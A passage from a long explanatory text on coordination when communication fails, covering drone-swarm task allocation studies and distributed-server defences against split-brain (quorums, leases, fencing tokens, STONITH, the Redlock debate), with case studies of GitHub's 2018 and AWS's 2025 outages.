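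Ponda and colleagues tested what happens when separated groups can still bid for any task. Their indoor trials used three small quadcopters and three ground vehicles, with a communication range of a tenth of the width of the test area. The team completed 22 tasks when vehicles bid freely with no adjustment for the broken links, 37 when a control centre divided all the tasks among them at every replanning, and 34 when the centre gave each new task only to the nearest suitable vehicle. Free bidding also used the most fuel, because vehicles kept travelling to tasks that others had already taken. The same pattern appeared in 200 simulated missions with 12 vehicles.

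The two better methods needed a control centre that could still reach every vehicle, so they would not help a swarm that had also lost contact with its operators. But the trials show that duplication can waste fuel and also reduce the number of tasks completed, if more work is waiting than the vehicles can finish. In the valley, A and B take over only after finishing their own areas, but if other hikers were missing nearby, *K* would include the delay in looking for them.

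### Fixed areas and meeting points

A swarm can avoid much of this bargaining if its operators assign areas before takeoff. Liu and Zhang compared this approach with bidding in simulations of drones delivering medicine and food after a disaster. Ten drones had 30 deliveries to make, each with a deadline, and could exchange messages only within 250 metres.

| How the drones shared the deliveries | Deliveries reached on time |
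|---|---|
| CBBA plan made once, with the drones already out of range of each other | 59% |
| CBBA bidding repeated whenever drones could communicate | 71% |
| Areas fixed before takeoff | 72% |
| Liu and Zhang's method | 79% |
| CBBA plan made once, with every drone in contact | 82% |

Under the fixed-area rule, each delivery belonged to the suitable drone that had started nearest to it. A drone that ran out of work could adopt an urgent delivery from another area. The rule required no negotiation and did as well as repeated CBBA bidding. However, the drones flew an average of 77 wasted kilometres per mission, partly because several adopted the same urgent delivery.

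The 59% figure understates how well keeping the last plan works, because those drones had never agreed on a plan. None of their opening messages reached anyone. When all the drones could communicate before setting off, they reached 82% of the deliveries on time and needed no messages afterwards. This is closer to what happens when a swarm loses contact partway through a mission. However, none of the simulated drones crashed, and keeping the plan does the most harm when a drone crashes.

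Under repeated bidding, deliveries changed hands a median of 660 times per mission, compared with 19 under the new method. This is partly because a drone using CBBA that loses one task also releases the later ones on its list. Drones also turned back halfway to a delivery when they met a better bidder. Liu and Zhang prevent this by locking a task once a drone is on its final approach, and they reduce long trips by lowering a drone's score for distant tasks. Drones can still bid normally for distant deliveries that are close to their deadline and that no drone seems to be handling.

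Drones can also reach the same plan separately if they all have the same data and program. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, simulated four robots dividing ten known targets while losing half their messages. An asynchronous version of CBBA settled on a stable plan in 9 of 100 attempts. Another method succeeded in all 100 because every robot worked out the whole team's assignments from the same map and starting positions, without sending any messages.

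That works only while the robots' data match. Robots using the second method averaged 1.7 repeat visits per mission once they started moving and lost some reports of finished targets. The simulation assumed that collision warnings always arrived, so it cannot show how dangerous repeat visits would be under heavy jamming.

A prearranged meeting lets the drones update their data. *CoCoPlan* (2026) points out that robot teams with limited links must coordinate the timing of their communication. In the valley, all four drones could agree before takeoff to meet over the lake at minute 41, the earliest D could get there after finishing the quarry. If all of them arrive, they know the search is complete and skip four unnecessary searches. If C and D are missing, B finishes the mill at minute 71 and A finishes the quarry at minute 80. Those times are 15 and 8 minutes later than if they had taken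 over at once.

The drones still need some way to communicate when they meet, but side by side they can use a much weaker signal, or a lamp. They also need a rule for latecomers, because if D arrives three minutes late, the others may have already left to search its area again.

### Predicting what silent teammates are doing

A drone that can't hear its partners may be able to estimate what they are doing. In another method that Lott and Honary tested, each robot plans for its teammates as well as for itself, then corrects the plan when messages show that a prediction was wrong. This method also produced a stable plan in all 100 attempts when half the messages were lost.

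More elaborate versions learn to predict what a missing message would have contained. In *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026) trained simulated agents in teams of two to four. Each agent had a second program that learned how its teammates' observations changed from one moment to the next. When a message failed to arrive, this program estimated the missing observation, and the agent acted on the estimate.

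An ordinary predictor learns equally from everything that happens in training, including the agents' early mistakes. Kafadar and colleagues gave more weight to moments when an action turned out better than the agent had estimated, so that the predictor learned mainly how competent teammates behave.

In one of the five tasks, one agent could see the target but not its own position, while the other could see both agents' positions but not the target. When every message arrived, the pair scored about −24, where zero is best. With no messages, the pair scored −103 using the ordinary predictor and −38 using the new one, which therefore recovered about five-sixths of the lost points. In two navigation tasks, the new predictor recovered about 30% and 40%. It did not improve scores in the remaining two tasks, where losing messages had barely lowered the ordinary predictor's scores.

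Kafadar and colleagues interrupted the messages but left every teammate working. A predictor that has learned how C searches the mill will keep estimating that C is searching it, even if C has crashed. The program that chooses the agent's actions also receives no label showing which observations are estimates. A swarm that relied on prediction alone would behave much like one that keeps its last plan, and would leave the same gap at the mill. It would need a separate rule for when to stop using the estimates, such as when a teammate misses a meeting.

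### How long an old plan stays useful

Avoiding collisions depends on much fresher information than dividing up a search does. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, Koirala and Campbell (2026) studied agents that cross paths on the way to their goals. At every step, each agent plans a short series of moves, makes the first one and revises the rest using messages from the others. If no messages arrive, it falls back on the plan from the previous step. It can adjust that plan to what it sees, but it sees only its nearest neighbour.

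In one simulation study, four agents lost communication for part of each run. In the study's example runs, all four reached their goals without colliding when messages were missing 50% or 75% of the time. At 95%, only one agent did. Over 50 runs at each level of loss, the success rate fell gradually as loss increased. In a separate comparison, the collision rate was 3% for agents with normal communication and 69% for agents with none.

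If the missing steps were spread at random, the average silence would last two steps at 50% loss, four at 75% and 20 at 95%. A plan a few steps old probably still describes roughly where everyone is going, but one 20 steps old may not. Real jamming can last for minutes, so the fallback suits brief interruptions better than long ones. Koirala and Campbell also ran their program on four small wheeled robots, which swapped corners without colliding, but that test did not include message loss.

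### When messages are worse than silence

Jamming blocks messages, but an opponent may also send false ones, and a broken link can leave a drone relying on outdated information. In *AgentComm-Bench*, Bansal and Gangwani (2026) tested four simulated agents on a 20-by-20 grid under six kinds of communication problems, including lost, late, outdated and conflicting information. They averaged each result over 30 runs.

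In the navigation task, a coordinator told each agent where to go. The agents reached 96.7% of their destinations with perfect communication, 10.0% when 80% of messages were lost, and 3.6% with no messages, when they just wandered. Sending every message twice raised completion at 80% loss from 10.0% to 21.9%. At 40% loss, the second copy raised completion from 55% to 86%. When those losses came in bursts, it raised completion only from 58% to 68%, because the bursts tended to remove both copies, as with the rescue robots' jammed radio.

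The perception task gave a different result. Each agent reported the objects it could see, and the team combined the reports. The score, out of 100, rewards finding real objects and penalises false detections. Agents that ignored each other's messages scored 95.8, while agents that used outdated or conflicting reports scored 14.0. Lost messages did no harm. The team accepted any object that a single agent reported, so a missing report added nothing, but a false one put a nonexistent object on the map.

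This task favoured ignoring messages, because the agents saw their own areas so well that messages didn't help even over a perfect link. The search task is a fairer test, because communication normally helped. Agents found 26.8% of the hidden targets when a coordinator assigned their zones, 20.7% when they searched at random without messages, and only about 9% when they followed badly outdated instructions.

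Bansal and Gangwani suggest a "circuit breaker" that stops an agent from using messages when the link becomes unreliable. For a swarm, the simplest version is an age limit on each kind of message. A report that an area is finished stays true for hours, but a report of a drone's position may be dangerous after a few seconds. An age limit does not protect against fresh messages forged by an opponent, so the drones also need to authenticate the sender.

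### Staying silent on purpose

Sometimes a working link is too dangerous to use because radio signals reveal where a drone is. The Hoover Institution, a US research centre, notes that military sensors are good at locating the source of such signals.

Each drone's safety conflicts with the swarm's. Kinsler, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Agent swarms*, point out that a drone exposes itself by transmitting and learns nothing, so it would do best to stay quiet and listen to the others. If every drone does this, they all lose track of each other and the swarm falls apart.

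In their model, drones aim each message at a particular partner, so they need to know roughly where that partner is. This knowledge fades with time, and messages restore it. For two drones that send equally often over equally good links, it settles where

*rx*(1 − *x*) = *x* − *m*.

Here *x* is the chance that a drone aims accurately, *m* is the chance that it finds its partner by luck, and *r* is how fast the drones send information that can get through, relative to how fast their knowledge fades. The left side is what messages restore, and the right side is what is lost over time. The following results are for *m* = 5%.

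| Sending rate (*r*) | Chance of aiming accurately (*x*) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 91% |
| 5 | 81% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 9% |

Halving a high sending rate reduces the drones' accuracy only slightly and halves the number of transmissions an enemy could detect. At a low rate, the same cut reduces accuracy far more, because a drone that has lost track of its partner will also miss it with the next message, and the partner then loses track of the drone too. A swarm trying to stay hidden can therefore transmit much less often, but it has to stop cutting the rate before accuracy begins to fall steeply.

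A drone also needs to know when to stop trying to reach a partner. Kinsler and colleagues propose that it time replies and stop sending to any partner that takes too long to respond. The drone doesn't need to know the partner's position, and it avoids exposing itself with useless transmissions. In their simulations, this method worked well for dropping poor links.

When drones stay silent deliberately, the others can't tell a hiding drone from a crashed one, so it is harder for them to choose between keeping the plan and taking over. The drones can reduce this confusion by agreeing before takeoff on a few times when each will transmit briefly. These transmissions would act as widely spaced heartbeat signals, but an enemy that worked out the schedule would know when to listen.

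### From trials to war

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested cooperating drones under these conditions in its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests in the Arizona desert. Up to six real aircraft flew alongside as many as 24 simulated ones. A human commander gave them objectives, then the testers cut off communications and satellite navigation for long periods. The aircraft divided up the work, searched for targets (including some that appeared without warning) and carried out mock attacks on them through simulated air defences.

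At the final demonstration of DARPA's CODE program in February 2019, six real aircraft flew with up to 14 simulated ones. Previously, a drone that lost contact with its operators returned to its last programmed mission, but CODE aircraft could share what they found and change the plan together (DARPA, 2019). The aircraft kept some contact with each other through "minimal communication", so the trials mainly tested the loss of a supervisor. DARPA does not report how often the aircraft duplicated each other's work or missed a target. The test aircraft had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft the military planned to equip with CODE.

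If a coordinated swarm loses a drone, the others take over its task or change their route. A large number of drones flying in a war is not necessarily a swarm of this kind. If ten operators fly ten drones, or ten drones each follow their own program, losing one changes nothing for the other nine. A drone light show is somewhere in between, because the drones can move together along paths fixed before takeoff but can't divide the work again if one fails.

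By that standard, the wars in Ukraine and Iran provide much more evidence of drones that work separately or under human direction than of swarms. According to the Hoover Institution, many Ukrainian drones operate largely on their own. The American drones that watched over recent operations against Iran were in constant contact with other crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and combined their observations with those of other sensors. This is coordination, but it doesn't require the drones to decide among themselves who does what. The Hoover Institution expects groups of drones that make decisions collectively in the "not-too-distant future".

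The ten drones that reportedly cut their own communications near Chasiv Yar in 2024 also fit this pattern. Unless they had been assigned separate areas beforehand, each was acting independently, and two could have dived at the same soldier. Armies have reasons to keep their most advanced systems secret, so one may have used a coordinated swarm in battle even though there are no public examples.

The Hoover Institution suggests a simpler design that armies could introduce sooner, in which one expensive drone controls many cheap ones by light. Narrow beams of light are much harder to jam or intercept than radio, although such links between aircraft are still at an early stage. The cheap drones would carry only a receiver, so they could not acknowledge an order or tell the leader that they had lost its signal. If an enemy shot down the leader, all the followers would stop receiving orders at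 once and could not consult each other. Designers would have to decide before takeoff whether the followers should then finish their last task, return or land.

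## Servers that cannot reach each other

A bank loses money if two of its servers pay out the same funds, which is a more serious problem than two drones wasting some battery by searching the same field. Engineers have therefore developed several ways to make sure that only one server acts when a network breaks.

Suppose a bank keeps copies of its accounts on two servers, North and South, which normally send each other a record of every withdrawal. A couple's joint account holds £100. The cable between the servers breaks, and a few minutes later one partner withdraws £80 through North while the other withdraws £80 through South. Each server finds £100 in its own copy and approves the withdrawal. By the time engineers repair the cable, the bank has paid out £160 and the account is £60 overdrawn, even though both servers followed their instructions. Engineers call this split-brain, which means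 that two parts of a system have lost contact and each acts as the sole authority.

The bank could tell both servers to refuse withdrawals whenever they lose contact, but then a single broken cable would stop every withdrawal. It could let only North approve withdrawals. But if South lost contact with North, it could not distinguish a crash from a broken cable, so it would have to either leave customers without cash or take over and risk split-brain. The bank could also divide the balance beforehand and let each server pay out up to £50 without contacting the other. That prevents an overdraft, but a customer could not withdraw £80 from one machine even if the account held enough.

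Davidson, Garcia-Molina and Skeen (1984), in *Consistency in a Partitioned Network*, surveyed the strategies databases could then use and judged them by the competing goals of keeping the data correct and keeping the service available. Most of the defences that follow give up some availability to keep the data correct.

### Letting only a majority act

A quorum is the number of members, usually a majority, that must agree before a group may act. Suppose the bank uses five servers, and a withdrawal counts only when three of them have recorded it. If a partition splits the servers three and two, only the group of three can keep processing withdrawals. Any two groups of three share at least one server, so whichever three are in contact next week, at least one of them will have a record of today's last withdrawal.

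Customers who can reach only the two stopped servers get no cash until the link returns, although both servers work. The documentation for etcd, a small database in which many server clusters keep their settings, describes it as a base for systems that never tolerate split-brain (separated groups of servers each acting on their own) and will accept such outages to avoid it.

With four servers, an even split would stop both sides, as with the four drones searching the valley. A fourth server can also make the service less reliable. If each server is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, a group of three lacks a majority about 0.03% of the time, a group of four about 0.06%, and a group of five about 0.001%. Four servers do worse than three because either group loses its majority when two servers are down, and that is more likely with four servers than with three.

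These figures depend on the servers failing separately. If the bank puts three servers in one building and two in another, a fire in the first building stops the service. With two servers in each building and the fifth somewhere else, the bank can lose any one site and still have a majority.

In most such systems, the majority elects one server as leader, and all requests go through it. Google's lock service Chubby works this way, as Burrows describes in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (2006). It typically has five servers, and when the leader fails, the others usually elect a new one within a few seconds. Two elections shortly before the paper was written took four and six seconds, but some took as long as 30.

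An old leader doesn't automatically learn that an election has replaced it. If North was the leader and is now on the minority side, it can't approve withdrawals, because it can't get three servers to record them. But it may still answer queries from its own copy and show a balance of £100 after the new leader has paid out £80. *LeaseGuard* (Davis, Demirbas and Deng, 2025) describes this problem in Raft, a widely used procedure for electing a leader and copying its records to the other servers. Elections are common in large systems. MongoDB's cloud database service runs about 200,000 groups of servers, and half of them hold an election in any given week.

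In Raft's original solution, the leader checks with a majority of servers before answering each query. This is safe but slow. When Davis and colleagues replaced this check with a time limit in one database, the number of writes the database could handle rose from about 1,000 to 10,000 a second.

### Authority that expires

That time limit is a lease, a grant of authority that expires at a set time unless renewed. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for computers that keep copies of files from a central server. A computer with a ten-second lease on a file can use its copy for ten seconds without asking whether the file has changed. If somebody wants to change the file, the server first asks the leaseholder for approval. If the leaseholder doesn't answer, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change.

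When a lease expires, the holder stops using its authority, and the grantor may give that authority to another computer. Like a pilot and a controller who have lost radio contact, the two computers can coordinate because they agreed on a time beforehand and each has a clock.

The clocks don't have to show the same time of day, but they do have to run at nearly the same speed. Suppose each clock's speed is wrong by at most a fraction *r*, and the lease lasts for a time *T*. The holder stops when its own clock has counted *T*. If that clock runs as slowly as possible, the true time that has passed is *T*/(1 − *r*). Meanwhile, the grantor's clock may be running as fast as possible, so it will show that more time has passed than really has. To be safe, the grantor must therefore wait until its own clock has counted at least

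*T*(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*).

For a ten-second lease, the wait is 10.2 seconds if clocks are accurate to within 1%, and 12.2 seconds if they may be wrong by 10%. The holder must also start counting when it requests the lease, not when the reply arrives. Otherwise, if the reply took five seconds to cross the network, the holder could keep using the lease for five seconds too long.

Gray and Cheriton point out that clock errors are dangerous only when the grantor's clock runs too fast or the holder's runs too slowly. The opposite errors make the holder give up its lease early, which only causes extra messages.

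A longer lease needs fewer renewals but causes a longer wait when its holder crashes. In Gray and Cheriton's calculations for files that only one computer used, a ten-second lease cut checking traffic to a tenth of what it would be if the computer asked every time. Longer leases saved little more. But according to Davis and colleagues, a ten-second lease makes the database TiDB unavailable for ten seconds after an election.

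Their own design shortens this gap. Until the old leader's lease expires, the new leader accepts changes without confirming them and answers any question that doesn't depend on uncertain records. In a test with a half-second wait, it answered 9,930 of 10,000 questions. But leases are easy to implement incorrectly. Davis and colleagues list faults in the lease code of two widely used versions of Raft, HashiCorp's and etcd's. Users reported them in 2016 and 2024, and all were still open when Davis and colleagues wrote.

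### A program that stops and starts again

The lease calculation assumes that the holder checks its clock and stops in time, but a frozen program does neither. Many programs occasionally pause to free unused memory, usually for a fraction of a second but sometimes for minutes. When the program resumes, it runs its next instruction as though no time had passed. If that instruction is to write to an account, the program does so even if its lease expired a minute ago and another server now holds it.

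Checking the lease just before writing does not solve the problem, because the program can freeze between the check and the write. Even a program that never freezes can send a message that arrives late. Kleppmann (2016) cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds.

Jepsen, a project that tests databases by deliberately causing faults, measured how many updates were lost when programs relied on locks in etcd. Five programs took turns holding a lock, a lease that only one program is meant to have at a time. Each read a shared list, waited about a second, and wrote the list back with one new item. With two-second leases and a pause every five seconds, about 18% of the updates that had appeared to succeed were missing at the end. Two programs sometimes held the same lock even when Jepsen caused no faults. Part of the cause was a bug, which etcd's developers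 fixed. The problem also occurs because leases can expire while programs are still working, and Jepsen concludes that longer leases and careful settings can make it rarer but can't eliminate it.

If authority instead lasts until the holder releases it, a holder that really has crashed blocks everyone else, as Hazelcast's *FencedLock* notes.

### Tokens 33 and 34

The next defence changes the storage system that receives the frozen program's writes. Each time the lease service grants a lease, it issues a fencing token, a number that rises with every grant. The holder attaches its token to each request, and the storage system refuses any request whose token is lower than the highest it has received.

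Suppose North and South now keep the account in one shared storage system and take turns holding a lease on it. The token numbers come from Kleppmann's example.

| Seconds | What happens | Highest token the storage has seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | North gets a ten-second lease and token 33, registers the token with the storage and reads a balance of £100 | 33 |
| 1 | A customer asks North for £80; North checks that its lease is valid, then freezes before writing | 33 |
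| 11 | The lease has expired; South gets a new one with token 34, registers it and reads £100 | 34 |
| 12 | A customer withdraws £30, and South writes a balance of £70 | 34 |
| 30 | North resumes and tries to write a balance of £20 with token 33; the storage refuses | 34 |

Without the token, North's £20 would have replaced South's £70, and the bank would have paid out £110 from an account with £100 in it. Instead, North has to start again: it requests a new lease, reads the £70 balance and declines the £80 withdrawal. This works only if the cash machine dispenses the money after the storage has accepted the write.

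South registers its token before reading because the storage can't refuse token 33 until it has received token 34. If South read the balance first and sent its token only with its write, North could wake up between the read and the write and change the balance, and South would then overwrite that change. *BtrLog* (2026) describes a storage system for cloud databases that prevents this in the same way. A new writer first installs its token on a quorum of the storage servers, which blocks the old writer.

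The storage has to do the check because an earlier check can be out of date by the time the write arrives. If the lease service confirmed that 33 was current and forwarded North's write, the message could still be delayed in the network for a minute while South took over. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same rule to AI programs that write software, under the heading "A lease is not write authority".

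The storage must also check the token and make the change in one indivisible step, called an atomic operation. Otherwise it could compare North's 33 with the highest token so far, accept it, and then process South's registration, read and write before making North's change. North's write would then go through even though it had become stale after the check.

Even when tokens provide the protection, leases reduce the number of requests that the storage has to refuse, according to etcd's documentation. Without leases, North and South would constantly overtake each other and have to start again.

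Tokens leave two further problems. If the lease service suffers split-brain, its two halves could each issue a token 34, so it needs its own quorum. A token also protects individual writes but not a series of them. If North is moving £50 between accounts and loses its lease after taking the money from the first, the storage will refuse the second write and the £50 will be in neither account. Jepsen gives the same warning about updates that take several steps. The bank needs the storage to accept both changes together or neither, or it needs South to find the unfinished transfer and complete it.

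### When the storage cannot check

Many older systems accept any write from a machine with the right password and have no way to receive a token. For these systems, Chubby can keep other machines from taking a lock for up to a minute after its holder disappears, so that the old holder's late messages arrive before a new holder starts work. Burrows calls this imperfect, and a message that was 90 seconds late, like those at GitHub, would arrive after the delay ended.

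A more forceful method is to switch off the suspect server before another takes over, so that the first can't resume later and write to the account. The usual name for this, according to ClusterLabs' *What Is Pacemaker?*, is STONITH, short for "Shoot The Other Node In The Head". Pacemaker, a program that keeps services running on a group of servers, can use a remotely controlled power switch to cut the suspect's electricity, or a network switch to disconnect it.

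The server that takes over needs confirmation that its partner's power is off, and whether it can get that depends on the design of the power switch. Red Hat's manual warns that a power failure looks exactly like a network failure from outside. Some servers have a small built-in controller that can turn them off remotely, but it may share the server's power supply. If that supply fails, the controller can't reply, and the surviving server can't determine whether its partner is off or merely unreachable. Red Hat therefore requires at least one switch that doesn't share the partner's power. The method also must not depend on the partner working properly, which rules out logging in to shut it down.

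If the fault has also cut the path to the power switch, the surviving server has the same problem as the generals: it is waiting for an acknowledgement that may not arrive. It can keep the service stopped until a person checks, or take over and risk split-brain.

A watchdog can restart an isolated server without a message from the others. It is a timer that restarts the server unless the server's software keeps resetting it, much like the command timer on Voyager. SUSE's *Configuring Node Fencing in a High Availability Cluster* describes a version that relies on the watchdog alone. When a server loses contact with the majority, its software stops resetting the timer, and the server restarts. The other servers only have to wait long enough to be sure the timer has run out. This is a lease that hardware enforces, so it works even if the whole server has frozen. It won't catch a single frozen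 program on an otherwise healthy server, because the rest of the software keeps resetting the timer.

Forced shutdown also has drawbacks that tokens don't. It stops all other work on a server that may have been healthy. If North and South lose contact and each can switch the other off, both may do so at the same moment and leave the bank with no server. Operators can prevent this by giving one server a head start of a few seconds, or by allowing only a group with a majority to order a shutdown. Cutting the power also does not recall messages the server has already sent.

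### The dispute over Redis locks

In February 2016 Kleppmann and Salvatore Sanfilippo argued in public about how much of this protection a lock needs. Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, had designed a locking method for it called Redlock. A program asks five separate Redis servers for a lock that expires after a set time, and it holds the lock if at least three agree quickly enough. Kleppmann argued that nobody should use Redlock where a mistake would damage data.

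His first objection was that Redlock issues no fencing tokens. It gives each lock holder a random value, which doesn't show who acquired the lock later. The storage therefore has no rising number to check, so a program that froze while holding the lock could wake up and overwrite its successor's work.

Kleppmann's second objection was that Redlock depends on reliable clocks. Suppose program 1 holds the lock on servers A, B and C. The clock on C then jumps forward, so the lock on C expires early, and program 2 takes the lock on C, D and E. Both programs now have three of the five servers. Any two majorities share a member, but this keeps a quorum safe only if the shared member still has a record of its earlier promise. When clocks are wrong, procedures such as Raft, in their original form, may become slow but don't make wrong decisions.

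Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez (2016), replied the next day. He argued that Redlock only needs clocks to run at roughly the same speed, for example to measure five seconds to within 10%, and that competent administrators can prevent clocks from jumping. But he accepted that Redis should switch to a clock that nobody can set forwards or backwards.

Sanfilippo also correctly rejected an example in which program 1 freezes while the servers' replies are on their way. Redlock compares the time before and after collecting the replies, and discards the lock if too much time has passed. But a program that freezes just after this check can still resume with an expired lock. Sanfilippo acknowledged this, but replied that every lock with an expiry time has the same weakness.

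Sanfilippo also disagreed about the tokens. He asked why anyone would need a strong lock if the storage can compare tokens and refuse old writes. He thought people need locks most when the thing they are protecting can't check anything, such as another company's service or a physical object that a machine moves. Where the storage can check, he suggested using Redlock's random value. A program first writes its value to the storage, and later makes its change only if that value is still there. This would stop North in the bank example, because South would have replaced North's value with its own. But if North's first message arrived late, it could replace South's value, and without a rising number to compare, the storage could not tell that North was the earlier holder.

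Kleppmann added a note saying that Sanfilippo had made some good points but that he stood by his own conclusions. Kleppmann has the better case for data like the bank's. Sanfilippo showed that Redlock is sturdier than Kleppmann's examples suggested, but even a sturdier lock can't stop a program that freezes while holding it from acting after the lock expires. Other expiring locks share this weakness, which is a reason to add tokens to them too. Sanfilippo is also right that some things can't check tokens, and no lock of this kind makes those fully safe.

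The two positions are close in practice. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that protect correctness. If two servers compile the same monthly report, the bank wastes a few pence of computing. For such jobs, he recommends a simple lock on one Redis server. *The Redlock Algorithm*, a guide on Sanfilippo's website, calls Redlock reasonable for most applications. Where a failed lock would be catastrophic, it suggests a quorum-based system or storage that checks fencing tokens.

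### Actions that nobody can fence

Some actions take effect where no check can block them. If North emails a customer and freezes before recording it, South will take over and send the email again. The customer's mail provider will deliver both copies because it doesn't check the bank's tokens. Similarly, a robot arm that has dropped a part into a machine can't undo the drop if its lease turns out to have expired.

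The bank can move the check as close to the action as possible. It could send all its emails through one gateway that refuses old tokens and records each message it sends. A robot arm's controller could compare tokens before each short movement, so that an arm following stale commands would stop within a second instead of at the end of a long sequence. But some gap always remains. If the gateway crashes after sending an email but before recording it, the record will be missing that email.

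South may then have to decide whether to repeat an action without knowing if it happened. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) advises programs that spend from a shared budget to look up the result if the outside service keeps a record they can query. If it doesn't, trying again can't show whether the action happened, and the program should leave the money reserved until evidence arrives.

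When waiting is also harmful, South can use the same rule as a drone deciding whether to take over a silent partner's area. If failing to send a payment reminder does ten times as much harm as sending it twice, South should resend it whenever there is more than a 9% chance that the first never went out. If a second dose of a drug would do twenty times as much harm as a missed one, a hospital's system should repeat the dose only if it is more than 95% sure that the patient did not get the first.

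Designers can also choose which mistake the system will make by changing the order of the steps. A cash machine that pays out £80 before the bank records the withdrawal may give the money away if it loses contact in between. A machine that waits for the record may instead charge a customer who receives nothing. Banks can correct the second mistake more easily, because the customer will complain and whoever counts the notes in the machine will find £80 too much.

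## Two outages: GitHub in 2018 and Amazon in 2025

GitHub and Amazon had many of the defences the bank needed, including majority votes, locks and leases, but both still had long outages. At GitHub, software moved authority to new servers within seconds of losing contact with the old ones. At Amazon, a program that had fallen behind carried out a plan that newer plans had replaced.

### GitHub loses contact for 43 seconds

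GitHub is a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. It keeps most of its other data, such as comments and login details, in clusters of database servers. In each cluster, one server (the primary) accepts all changes and the others copy them. In 2018 the primaries were in a data centre on the US East Coast.

A program called Orchestrator replaced failed primaries. Copies of it ran at several sites, and only a copy with majority support could order a replacement. GitHub (2018) described this design four months before the outage and reported that a replacement usually took 10 to 13 seconds.

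The times below come from GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis*.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 October, 22:52 | Maintenance work cuts off the East Coast data centre for 43 seconds; the other copies of Orchestrator form a majority and promote servers on the West Coast |
| 23:02 | Engineers find that many clusters are in an unexpected state, with only West Coast servers listed |
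| 23:07 | They lock the tools for releasing new software, so that nothing else changes |
| 23:19 | They pause some services that write to the databases |
| 22 October, 00:41 | They are restoring the East Coast servers from backups |
| 11:12 | The primaries are back on the East Coast, but dozens of copies are hours out of date |
| 16:24 | The copies have caught up |
| 23:03 | GitHub finishes the backlog of delayed work |

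The 43-second break had degraded the service for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

### Why the majority vote did not protect the data

Orchestrator's majority voted on which server should be the primary but did not vote on each change to the data, whereas the majority in the bank's five-server system did. A primary normally confirmed a change once a copy in its own data centre had received it. If no copy replied within half a second, the primary could confirm the change anyway.

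When the link broke, the East Coast servers therefore held confirmed changes that had not reached the West Coast. Programs inside the cut-off data centre could also keep writing to the old primary, which could not be notified that the other sites had replaced it. One of the busiest clusters ended up with 954 changes that the West Coast lacked. Since the West Coast was now also accepting changes, neither side could simply copy from the other.

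GitHub had described this risk in June. It was working on a way to shut down a cut-off primary from inside the same data centre, but considered it very costly to rule out split-brain entirely. *Un-split brain MySQL via gh-mysql-rewind*, by GitHub's database team, adds that the engineers expected the split-brain but not the need to move the primaries back.

GitHub's engineers had to move the primary databases back to the East Coast because many of GitHub's programs were still there. Most of those programs' database requests now had to cross the country, and the programs could not cope with the delay. Orchestrator had followed its settings, which allowed an arrangement that the rest of GitHub could not use.

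Meta (2023) describes building the vote into the database itself. Meta's version of MySQL, the database software that GitHub also used, copies data using Raft, and Meta reports that it writes about as fast as before. GitHub's sites were on opposite coasts, so this protection would have slowed its response to every change unless it had added a second site nearby.

### Why GitHub chose the slower recovery

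Switching back to the East Coast servers would have made GitHub fast again much sooner, but it would have discarded the more than 30 minutes of changes that the West Coast had accepted by the time engineers were ready to act. The engineers kept the West Coast data and rebuilt the East Coast servers to match it, which took hours because some clusters held terabytes of data.

Losing a user's change can do more lasting harm than slowing a website, because the change may be gone for good, especially if its author never notices. GitHub put the integrity of users' data ahead of usability and speed, and paused notifications to other companies' software to protect data it had already received. Engineers also saved the stray East Coast changes and began sorting through them, though users had already made some of those changes again.

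If Orchestrator had waited one minute before moving authority across the country, the link would have returned first and the outage would probably have been avoided. But whenever the data centre really failed, the same wait would have meant an extra minute without database changes. If that minute is as bad as a minute of degraded service, waiting is worthwhile unless real failures outnumber brief breaks like this one by more than about 1,450 to one.

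GitHub decided to stop Orchestrator from promoting primaries in another region. If the East Coast data centre were destroyed, people would have to order the move to another region themselves.

### An old plan replaces a new one at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and databases to other companies. One of its databases, DynamoDB, also supports many of AWS's own services. To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up the database's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book, and receives a numerical address.

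DynamoDB has hundreds of entry points in each region, and software keeps their addresses up to date. A planner writes plans that list the entry points and how much traffic each should get. Three identical programs called enactors apply the plans from separate locations, so updates continue if one fails.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the outage in Northern Virginia on the night of 19 October 2025. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team gave more detail in a conference talk, which Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. An enactor needed a lock on an address before changing it. One enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row and waited after each attempt, while the others moved on to newer plans. The plan numbers below are Howard's illustrations.

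| Step | What happens | Plan in force at the main address |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The slow enactor checks that plan 110 is newer than the plan in force | An earlier plan |
| 2 | It waits for locks while the other enactors apply newer plans | Rises steadily |
| 3 | A second enactor finishes applying plan 145 and starts deleting very old plans | 145 |
| 4 | The slow enactor gets the lock and applies plan 110 without repeating its check | 110 |
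| 5 | The second enactor deletes plan 110 because it is so old | None |
| 6 | The enactors try to apply newer plans and fail | None |

Programs that looked up DynamoDB now received a valid reply with no addresses in it. The enactors could not repair this because each update also had to save the plan it was replacing as a fallback. There was no such plan, so the whole update failed.

The addresses disappeared at 11:48 pm Pacific time, and engineers restored them at 2:25 am. *How AWS deals with a major outage* (Gergely, 2025) reports that a smaller network fault had started a few seconds before the first DynamoDB alerts and misled the team. The engineers had also never needed to edit these records by hand. They stopped the enactors to prevent interference, deleted the broken entry and pointed the address at a saved plan.

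### Where a check would have refused the plan

Each of the slow enactor's updates at step 4 could succeed only if it still held the lock, which it did. The lock controlled which enactor could write but did not ensure that the plan was still current. The only check of the plan's age had happened at step 1.

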